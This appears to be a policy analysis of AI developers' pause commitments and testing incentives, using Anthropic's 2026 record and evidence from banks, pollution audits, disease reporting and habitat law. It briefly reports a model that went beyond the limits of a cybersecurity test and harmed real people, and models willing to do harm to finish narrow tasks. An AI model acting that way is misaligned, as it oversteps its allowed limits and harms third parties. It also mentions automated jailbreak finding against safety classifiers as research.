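| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters, due 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
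| Policy framework on the pace of AI development, due 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method that would find as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it set this goal on 19 February with only "moderate confidence" of achieving it. The company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September. The system did better than people in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

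Anthropic reached this goal 12 weeks early, but it set the goal and judged the result itself. Better AI models probably helped too, since the plan relied on automation. Finding more jailbreaks makes a model safer only if the company fixes the weaknesses.

The changes in May show how easily Anthropic can revise nonbinding goals. Anthropic wrote in its change log that it had postponed the first moonshot phase, ten days before it was due, to move resources to another Roadmap goal. It also wrote that it was starting a major project on data retention but did not need a public date, because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". Both decisions may have been sensible, but under the old ASL-3 rule, staff could not have moved a deadline this way without also holding back a model that needed the protections.

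The new goal on the pace of development goes beyond safeguards for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought rules against releasing dangerous models might also need to address how fast research moves.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, and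 that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from teams that build and run models to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow.

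Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, although some news reports treated the six weeks as a release delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

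The pause on releases closely resembles a safeguard-conditioned pause, since the models existed and Anthropic was holding them back until their safeguards improved. The pretraining delay came before there was a model to test. Anthropic took both steps nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, which is evidence that a company will sometimes wait without such a promise. But Anthropic chose the standard itself and will judge when it has met it. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current, so the company had not turned the delay into a new rule.

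### Critics who call the delay too small

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay but estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

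The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods during the six weeks, so the model they train in January can be better than the one they would have trained in November. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He predicts that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of its research.

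Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can be long for a company with customers waiting but do little to slow AI progress as a whole. The delay could also have a benefit that Lifland's estimate leaves out. If Anthropic uses the time to protect the model's weights, the model will be harder to steal whenever it is released. Lifland's group wants much more, including a pause in AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

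### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster. If they had expected Anthropic to lose much of its business because of it, the shares could have risen this much only on extraordinary good news from elsewhere.

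The rise does not show that the delay cost nothing. At the $100 million a week assumed in the earlier cost model, a six-week delay would cost $600 million, less than 1 percent of the $81 billion Anthropic had just raised by listing its shares. A daily movement this large could easily hide a loss of that size.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the return they would have expected that day, given how the whole market moved, from the share's actual return. They estimate the expected return from the share's past behaviour, but Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Investors also had other news to react to. Amodei's essay called for legislation that would restrain competitors too, and Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Some investors may have taken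 the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead.

Anthropic also chose when to delay and for how long, and a company is most likely to pause voluntarily when doing so would do it little harm. The effect of this delay on Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how much a mandatory pause would harm a company if it came at a bad time, with no known end date and a competitor about to launch.

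### Other reasons for the same investment

The summer's incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation for Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic found break-ins in its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own incidents on poor operational security and on models willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The November delay was meant to improve the same two things, security and alignment.

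Anthropic had already slowed some training before the November delay. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to improve safety after the incidents. OpenAI did this without having made Anthropic's policy change, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the policy did. Amodei said that no specific incident caused the November delay, but several incidents together could still have changed the company's priorities.

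The stock market listing on 19 November gave Anthropic shareholders who might object to delays, but also enough money to afford them. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day, shortly after a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with it in recent months. This criticism gave Anthropic good reason to make a visible gesture, as did the prospect of new laws. CyberScoop reports that regulating AI was a priority for the incoming Democratic majority in Congress.

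None of these pressures explains why Anthropic met its first Roadmap goals by early April. They could explain most of what it did after July, including the staff transfers. Those transfers can also count against the company, because it would not have needed to move more than 100 people so abruptly if its safety teams had been large enough. Safety work may have slackened in the spring, after Anthropic dropped the promise, and recovered only when the incidents alarmed its leaders. Monthly headcounts for the safety teams since February would show whether this happened.

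## Evidence from banking, pollution, disease and wildlife rules

Anthropic's record covers one company over a few months when many things changed at once. Other fields allow better comparisons, because researchers can study hundreds of factories or thousands of loans under one rule. In each case below, bad news brings an expensive duty or penalty. Banks understated their risks, pollution auditors made up readings, some African governments appear to have stopped reporting disease, and landowners cut down trees before rare birds could move in. But when an Indian state changed who chose and paid the auditors, false reports fell by about 80 percent and factories polluted less.

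### When banks estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Under the older international rules, every loan in a broad category needed the same share of capital. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, instead let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank had to hold. A high estimate therefore cost the bank money, much as a high score on a danger test can cost an AI developer money.

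*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies German banks during the introduction of the rule. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a large bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not others. The paper compares banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined the capital requirement, which cut the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

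The lower estimates were also less accurate. Borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, and using the actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on others, which suggests they knew about the risk. They understated the risk most where doing so saved the most capital, and banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same company.

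Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The gap was larger for new loans. Banks' estimates for 2010 fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the models measured risk less well once capital requirements depended on them. AI tests could similarly get worse, without anyone altering a score, if staff had less reason to keep improving them.

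American data show more directly which banks skewed their estimates. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter, using data on 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's 69 percent above it.

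Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. If a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent. The effect was stronger for large loans and for private companies, which outsiders know little about. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

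Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained by a fixed tendency of banks with little capital to be more relaxed about risk. These banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, so they were apparently setting prices with information that they left out of the estimates. The study shows which banks reported less risk than others, but it doesn't establish whose estimates were right.

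The banking evidence gives some reason to expect the weakest tests from AI developers whose safeguards are far from ready, because their position resembles that of banks short of capital. But a bank that estimates a higher risk only has to find more capital, while an AI developer that does so may have to pause. Banks also understated their risks even though a supervisor had approved their models in advance.

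### When the company chooses the tester

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state's pollution board. The board could fine or close a factory that broke the limits, and in the year before the study it cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories.

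The audit scheme had rules meant to keep audits honest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

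Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 factories. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
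- In the second year, the auditor's fee ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely the readings matched the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the original and repeat readings for particulates, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler. It shows the share of readings just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

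| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59 percent did. They also reported too few very clean factories. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one. A cluster of results just below a threshold can therefore come from careless measurement as well as from hiding bad results.

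Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut such reports by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment could not separate their effects. However, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, so the pay change probably helped on its own.

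About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the factories were responding to the penalties they expected rather than to the limit itself.

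This is the closest these studies come to showing the early investment that supporters of pause rules hope for. The penalties had existed for years, but factories cut their pollution only once they expected the board to receive honest readings. This fits the cost model's result that better testing makes preparation more worthwhile. However, the factories were already subject to the limits, whereas an AI developer would have to spend money on safeguards for an ability that its models might not have for another two years.

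Outside AI testers may lose access to the next model if they report bad news, much as Gujarat's auditors could lose a client. But developers run most of their own tests, so changing outside testers' incentives would affect only part of the system.

The pollution board approved the changes statewide in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. A computer now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a factory.

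### When reporting bad news brings sanctions

A government that finds a disease outbreak faces a choice like that of an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model. If the government reports the outbreak, other countries may send medical help, but they may also restrict trade and travel. Staying silent protects its trade for the moment, but the disease may spread.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) modelled this choice in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* and found that some sanctions encourage honesty. Suppose a country would lose $100 million in trade by reporting an outbreak and $20 million by staying silent, because its trading partners are slightly suspicious of silent countries. Silence then saves it $80 million. If its partners become more suspicious and the loss from silence rises to $70 million, silence saves only $30 million, and the medical help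 that reporting brings might be worth more than that.

Their model also shows that better detection may not lead to more reporting. A more accurate test makes a positive report more convincing, so other countries restrict trade more severely. Better AI tests could likewise fail to increase reporting if a clear result brought a longer pause than an ambiguous one.

Evidence from Africa fits the idea that governments respond to these incentives. After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. Many pilgrims could not afford the $55 vaccine, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with meningitis, so governments had a reason not to report cases. In 1996, after another large outbreak, an international group began to supply subsidised vaccines, but only to countries that could show their cases had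 passed an epidemic threshold, which gave governments a reason to report them.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) followed 54 African countries through both changes and used measles, which neither change affected, for comparison. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend, or nearly three countries a year. Once reporting brought vaccines, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting showed no similar pattern. Measured against measles, the fall in meningitis reporting shrank to 3.4 points and became less certain, but the later rise remained strong.

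Reporting fell most in countries that had rarely had large outbreaks. Governments with a long history of meningitis could not plausibly claim to have none, and most kept reporting. By the same reasoning, a developer can more easily keep quiet about an ability if its earlier models scored low than if they came close to the threshold.

In principle, a penalty for outbreaks also encourages governments to prevent them. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that prevention explains the fall in reporting, because more vaccination should also have reduced outbreaks in the worst-affected countries, where reporting fell much less. They warn that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. The vaccine programme also standardised reporting, which may account for some of the later rise.

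The vaccines have no exact equivalent in AI. They were a reward that made honest reporting less damaging to a country and also helped it deal with its outbreak. A developer that reports a dangerous ability usually gets no outside help with its safeguards.

### Avoiding the trigger

The American Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal or damage its habitat. This expensive restriction applies only if the animal is present, so landowners in North Carolina could legally avoid it by cutting down suitable forest before the animal moved in.

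The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, although it will use younger ones. Under 1985 guidelines, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Keeping 200 acres of mature pine for one colony meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. The National Association of Home Builders wrote in a guide that the safest approach for owners was the "scorched earth" technique of keeping land in a condition that protected species could not occupy.

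Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners behaved this way. They studied 1,199 forest plots between 1984 and 1990 and compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, allowing for the age, type and value of the trees. Owners with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during those years, while owners with 171 colonies in that area had a 51 percent chance.

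Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. One owner, Ben Cone, made a similar change, cutting at 40 years instead of 80.

The researchers estimate that early cutting removed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of potential habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. In the early 1980s, private land in the Sandhills, the area of the state with the most woodpeckers, had only 84 colonies. The law also protected existing colonies, so the study does not show that woodpeckers would have done better without it. The difference in cutting was fairly small, so most owners seem to have behaved much as they would have without the law.

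A proposed rule can have this effect before it comes into force. Lueck and Michael describe how, in 1999, regulators in North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally would in a year.

The woodpecker case resembles a developer's decision not to run a test, since both happen before anything has triggered the rule and both are usually legal. But cutting the trees destroyed what the law was meant to protect, whereas a developer could avoid a threshold in a way that would make its model safer, by removing dangerous knowledge. It could, for instance, leave certain biology papers out of the training data. Whether avoidance does harm therefore depends on whether the developer removes the ability or only avoids producing evidence of it.

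In 1995 the government introduced a programme called Safe Harbor to change the owners' incentives. An owner who protects an agreed number of woodpeckers faces no further restrictions on the land if more arrive. The programme began after the period Lueck and Michael studied, so they could not test whether it worked.

### When regulators reward self-reporting

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them can receive much lower penalties. This addresses the problem in the Coors case, where disclosure led to a large fine.

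Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that report themselves also police themselves better. They found that regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, and that the companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. The regulators' trust seems to have been justified on the whole.

Lighter inspection was not justified for every company that reported voluntarily. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that, among facilities with good records, those that had committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases. They found no such evidence for facilities with poor records. Some companies may have reported voluntarily mainly to get inspectors to leave them alone.

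Companies also chose whether to report, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. The study is better evidence that self-reporting can identify careful companies than that rewards make careless companies improve. The same problem would arise with AI developers, because those most willing to disclose a dangerous result may already take such results the most seriously.

Lower fines would also help a factory with a leak more than an AI developer without safeguards, because the developer would still have to pause for just as long.

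### How far the evidence applies to AI

These studies support the critics' prediction that people look less hard for bad news, or report less of it, when it would hurt them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to study rules that they already suspect people of evading. Preparation is also harder to observe than evasion, because a company that builds safeguards early may never trigger the rule and so may leave no event for researchers to record.

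The studies also leave out one way AI developers can avoid a halt, which is to revise their own frameworks. A bank could not rewrite Basel II, and a factory could not raise its own pollution limit. AI developers usually can change their frameworks, so they may have less need to distort their tests. A law that took this power away could make a promise to pause more credible, but it could also make distorted testing more attractive.

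Several other differences affect how well the remedies would work:

| Field | Cases studied | What could expose a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans in the United States | 14,870 loans, with new estimates every quarter | Later defaults, and other banks' estimates |
| Pollution in Gujarat | 473 factories, with three audit visits a year | A second measurement at the same place |
| Meningitis in Africa | 54 countries over 23 years | Sick travellers and informal reports |
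| Dangerous AI abilities | About a dozen developers, each with a few major models a year | Stronger tests, or harm after release |

The weakness of AI tests probably matters most. In Gujarat, an engineer with standard equipment could check an auditor's figure within days, whereas a second AI tester using the same methods as the first might miss the same ability and confirm a false result. Random assignment and fixed fees would make testers more willing to report what they found, but would not improve the tests themselves. Paying testers for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody would have a reliable figure to compare their results with.

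The small number of AI developers makes any remedy hard to evaluate. Suppose a reform worked as well on them as it did in Gujarat, where it cut false results from 29 percent to about 5 percent. If researchers applied it to six of twelve developers, they might see two false results in the group without the reform and none in the group with it. But even if the reform did nothing, two false results would fall in the same group 45 percent of the time. A regulator with only a dozen developers could, however, check each one closely, whereas Gujarat's pollution board is responsible for about 20,000 factories.

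Severe harm from AI is also too rare for developers to check their estimates against it. If a bank estimates that each of 10,000 borrowers has a 0.38 percent chance of defaulting within a year, about 38 should default. If 60 do, either the economy has worsened or the bank was too optimistic. But suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe, when the true chance is 10 percent. There is still a 90 percent chance that the model won't contribute to one, in which case the estimate will seem right.

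By the time harm occurs, it may be too late to fix. A factory can install a filter next season, and a bank can usually raise more capital if it notices its mistake before a crisis. An epidemic leaves much less time to respond. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) describes how health officials in China's Guangdong province told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002. In late February, an infected doctor from the province spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people. By May the disease, SARS, had infected 7,000 people in 30 countries. A dangerous AI model could be even harder to contain, because the developer can't get its weights back once someone has copied them.

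## Rules that make testing worthwhile for the developer

An AI developer has little reason to test thoroughly if finding a dangerous ability would cost it more than missing one. A regulator could require thorough tests, which works well in the cost model when the developer can have its safeguards ready soon. When the safeguards are years away, compulsory testing mainly gives the developer a stronger reason to get the pause rule changed. The requirement then has to be combined with a cheaper way to comply, a much higher cost for missing a danger, or limits on rivals. Some proposals from November 2026 use pause triggers that don't depend on finding a danger, although developers can game those too.

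### Choosing and paying the testers

In Gujarat, false pollution reports fell sharply after factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors. For AI, a public body could assign testers, and a levy on large developers could fund a fixed fee for them. This would raise the chance of detection, d(e), because testers would no longer risk losing their next job by reporting a danger.

Lifland quotes Amodei's November outline of legislation that would require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Licensing can keep out incompetent testers, but if developers could choose among the licensed ones, they could still favour the most lenient.

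Testers also come from a small group of people who may later want to work for the companies they test. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, says the state will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Two contributors to that report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on joining a company soon after testing its models would help, but it would make testers harder to recruit.

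A developer can weaken a test without influencing the tester, for instance by handing over an early version of the model or limiting how much the tester can use it. Elicitation standards address this. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could achieve. Someone still has to judge what counts as state of the art, and a developer can work through a list of approved methods and try nothing else.

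A regulator could also pay a second team a bounty for any dangerous ability it finds that the first team missed. An unclaimed bounty would not prove that the model is safe, however.

The largest cost of better testing may come from delaying the release. In the worked example, thorough tests cost $10 million, but holding the release for the Code's 20 business days of testing would cost another $400 million. Preparing and testing thoroughly would then cost $1,040 million, and a developer free to choose would do neither, which would cost $700 million. To avoid this delay, testers need to start while the developer is still finishing the model.

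### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies agreed to set safety standards, had recommended similar steps across the industry.

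Embedded evaluators can see what test results don't show, such as who turned down a proposed test or how a borderline score became a pass. They can also see what a company leaves out of its public reports, as METR did at Anthropic.

The arrangement adds a security risk, since every extra person with access to sensitive systems is another possible source of leaks. A company could also undermine it by steering evaluators away from awkward projects or vetoing what they publish, as Anthropic could have done with METR's reviews. Evaluators with a legal right to report directly to a regulator would depend less on the company's goodwill.

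SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage severe risks if they report a substantial danger, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This mainly raises the private cost of a miss, M, because outsiders are more likely to learn that managers refused a test, and it places little burden on the public. But if managers let a launch date cut testing short, there is little for anyone to report, and a product engineer who notices the missing tests may not have the same protection.

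### How compulsory testing strains the pause rule

Suppose a law requires the developer in the cost model to run thorough tests but leaves it free to rewrite its pause rule. If the developer drops the rule, it releases the model regardless of the test results. Its expected cost is then $500 million, or $510 million including the compulsory tests. The table gives all figures in millions of dollars.

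| Wait for safeguards if the developer prepares | Lowest cost under the rule, tests optional | Saving from dropping the rule | Lowest cost under the rule, thorough tests compulsory | Saving from dropping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 640 | 140 | 640 | 130 |
| 20 weeks | 700 | 200 | 1,360 | 850 |
| 150 weeks, even with preparation | 1,900 | 1,400 | 6,810 | 6,300 |

With a four-week wait, compulsory testing gives managers a strong reason to fund the safeguards, as the law's supporters would want. A safety team that executives cannot overrule has the same effect.

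With a 20-week wait, the law does make the developer prepare, but preparing saves it only $50 million over testing unprepared. The saving from dropping the rule more than quadruples. With a 150-week wait, which is closer to Anthropic's position on ASL-4, dropping the rule saves $6.3 billion. Weak tests had let the developer keep its promise fairly cheaply, and once the law rules them out, changing the promise is the cheapest option.

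A legislature could also put the pause into law so that the developer could not change it. The developer would then have the same $6,300 million incentive to lobby for a weaker law.

### Fines, liability and audits

Making a miss more expensive narrows the gap, because it makes releasing a dangerous model worse for the developer relative to pausing. In the 20-week case with compulsory tests, the developer gains nothing from dropping the rule once a miss costs it about $2,890 million, $1,890 million more than in the example. At 150 weeks, a miss would have to cost $15,000 million.

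State fines are far below this. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, as Gallagher reports. New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. At the model's $100 million a week, a $1 million fine equals the cost of less than two hours of pause. The true cost of a delay is uncertain, but Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. If a late release cost the company 1 percent of that revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million a week, and the fine would equal the loss from less than two days of delay.

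Fines that grow with a company's revenue are more serious. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, which in the model equals the loss from a six-week pause. The company would still discount that figure by its chance of not being caught.

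SB 53 fines developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which deters them from hiding bad results. But a developer that ran only weak tests can truthfully say that it found nothing, so the fine can make it safer not to look for problems. If developers also had to state how many attempts, which tools and how much time their tests allowed, they could be fined for misstating how thoroughly they tested.

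Lawsuits can cost far more than these fines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability cannot ensure safety without regulation.

Under a reasonable-care standard, unlike under strict liability, a developer that never found a model's danger can defend itself by arguing that it could not have known. A developer that knew of the danger and released the model anyway has plainly been careless. The rule therefore encourages testing only if courts treat weak testing as careless in itself. A published elicitation standard would give judges something to compare the developer's tests with.

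Audits make fines and lawsuits more likely to succeed. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But an auditor can only check a company against a standard, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. In financial auditing, by contrast, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly accepts this and suggests that the government set the outcomes while licensed private bodies work out the technical methods.

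### Making a finding less expensive

Regulators could reward an AI developer for self-reporting by reviewing its safeguards faster or letting it keep earning some revenue during the pause. These would be better rewards than the lower fines that American environmental regulators offer for self-reporting, which would not shorten the pause.

Safeguards that increase in steps could provide that revenue. After reporting a danger, the developer might at first sell the model only to vetted customers, with the riskiest subjects blocked, then widen access as its protections improved. The interim measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy were a limited version of this.

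Suppose restricted sales cut the weekly cost of a pause from $100 million to $25 million. Even for an unprepared developer, a 30-week pause then costs $750 million, which is less than a miss would cost, so the developer would rather know about the danger. Its cheapest choice is to test thoroughly without preparing, which costs about $398 million. It has no reason to drop the rule, because it would make the same choice without one.

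The drawback is that the developer no longer builds safeguards early, which was the purpose of threatening a pause. A regulator could allow restricted sales only for developers that had funded their safeguards before testing. In the 20-week case, preparing and testing thoroughly would then cost $685 million, slightly less than the $700 million cost of doing neither. If thorough tests were also compulsory, dropping the rule would save $175 million instead of $850 million.

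Developers could game this approach by funding a token safeguards plan or vetting customers carelessly. The public would also bear some risk during the restricted period, because a vetted customer can misuse a model or let someone else use it. The approach also has limits when safeguards would take a very long time. If the wait were 150 weeks, dropping the rule would still save about $1,240 million, even with compulsory tests and restricted sales for everyone.

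Public money for preparation lowers s, the developer's own spending on safeguards. If a government paid the whole $400 million, preparing and testing thoroughly would cost the developer $240 million with a four-week wait. With a 20-week wait it would still cost $960 million, and the developer would be better off doing neither. Subsidies therefore help most where a lack of money is delaying the safeguards. For the strongest security, expert help from national security agencies could be more useful than money, since it might shorten the wait. Companies might claim either kind of support for work they would have done anyway, but there is a precedent in the subsidised vaccines that encouraged African governments to report meningitis.

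### Presuming danger and adding a margin

A rule can also require that a model be treated as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. An unprepared developer that ran only cursory tests would then be certain to face a 30-week pause, and its expected cost would rise from $700 million to $3,000 million. Preparing and testing thoroughly, with the four-week wait, would still have an expected cost of $640 million and is clearly the best choice.

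This result depends on thorough tests being able to clear a harmless model. If they clear fewer than one harmless model in five, the developer is better off skipping them, building the safeguards and accepting a four-week pause every time, at a cost of $800 million. As tests become less able to rule out danger, a presumption still encourages safeguards but gives the developer less reason to test.

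In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project expects such a rule to fail in practice. The rule would require a company to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, but Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. This objection is strong for the most capable models but weaker for a bounded danger, such as help with a known biological weapon, because testers can at least try to break the safeguards.

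A safety margin makes the duty apply before a model reaches the danger line, but its value depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the rule applies one level below the line on the ten-point scale used by Bova and colleagues. Under their detection formula, the thorough tester from the earlier example has an 86 percent chance of having triggered the rule by the time a model reaches the line, while a tester with a quarter of that sensitivity has a 39 percent chance. The weaker tester would need a margin of four levels to reach 86 percent.

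A regulator could require wider margins from developers with weaker tests. Better testing would then let a developer go further before it needed the safeguards, which reverses the usual incentive. But the rule would also require safeguards for a larger number of harmless models, and it would give developers good reason to exaggerate how sensitive their tests are.

### Limits on computing power and on the use of new models

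The simplest way to stop a developer from avoiding a finding is to set a limit that doesn't depend on what it finds. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year.

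Under such a cap, a developer loses nothing by testing thoroughly, because a bad result doesn't change its limit. But a fixed cap gives it no particular reward for finishing a safeguard. A company could try to pass off capabilities research as customer service or safety work, which is why the proposal needs auditors. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, which is a first step towards the proposed disclosure but not towards the cap.

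Under a different automatic limit in Amodei's outline, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would apply whether or not tests had found a danger, and would give testers time before the model began to speed up research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it covered every small improvement. If it did not, a company could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

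### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. They measure both after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

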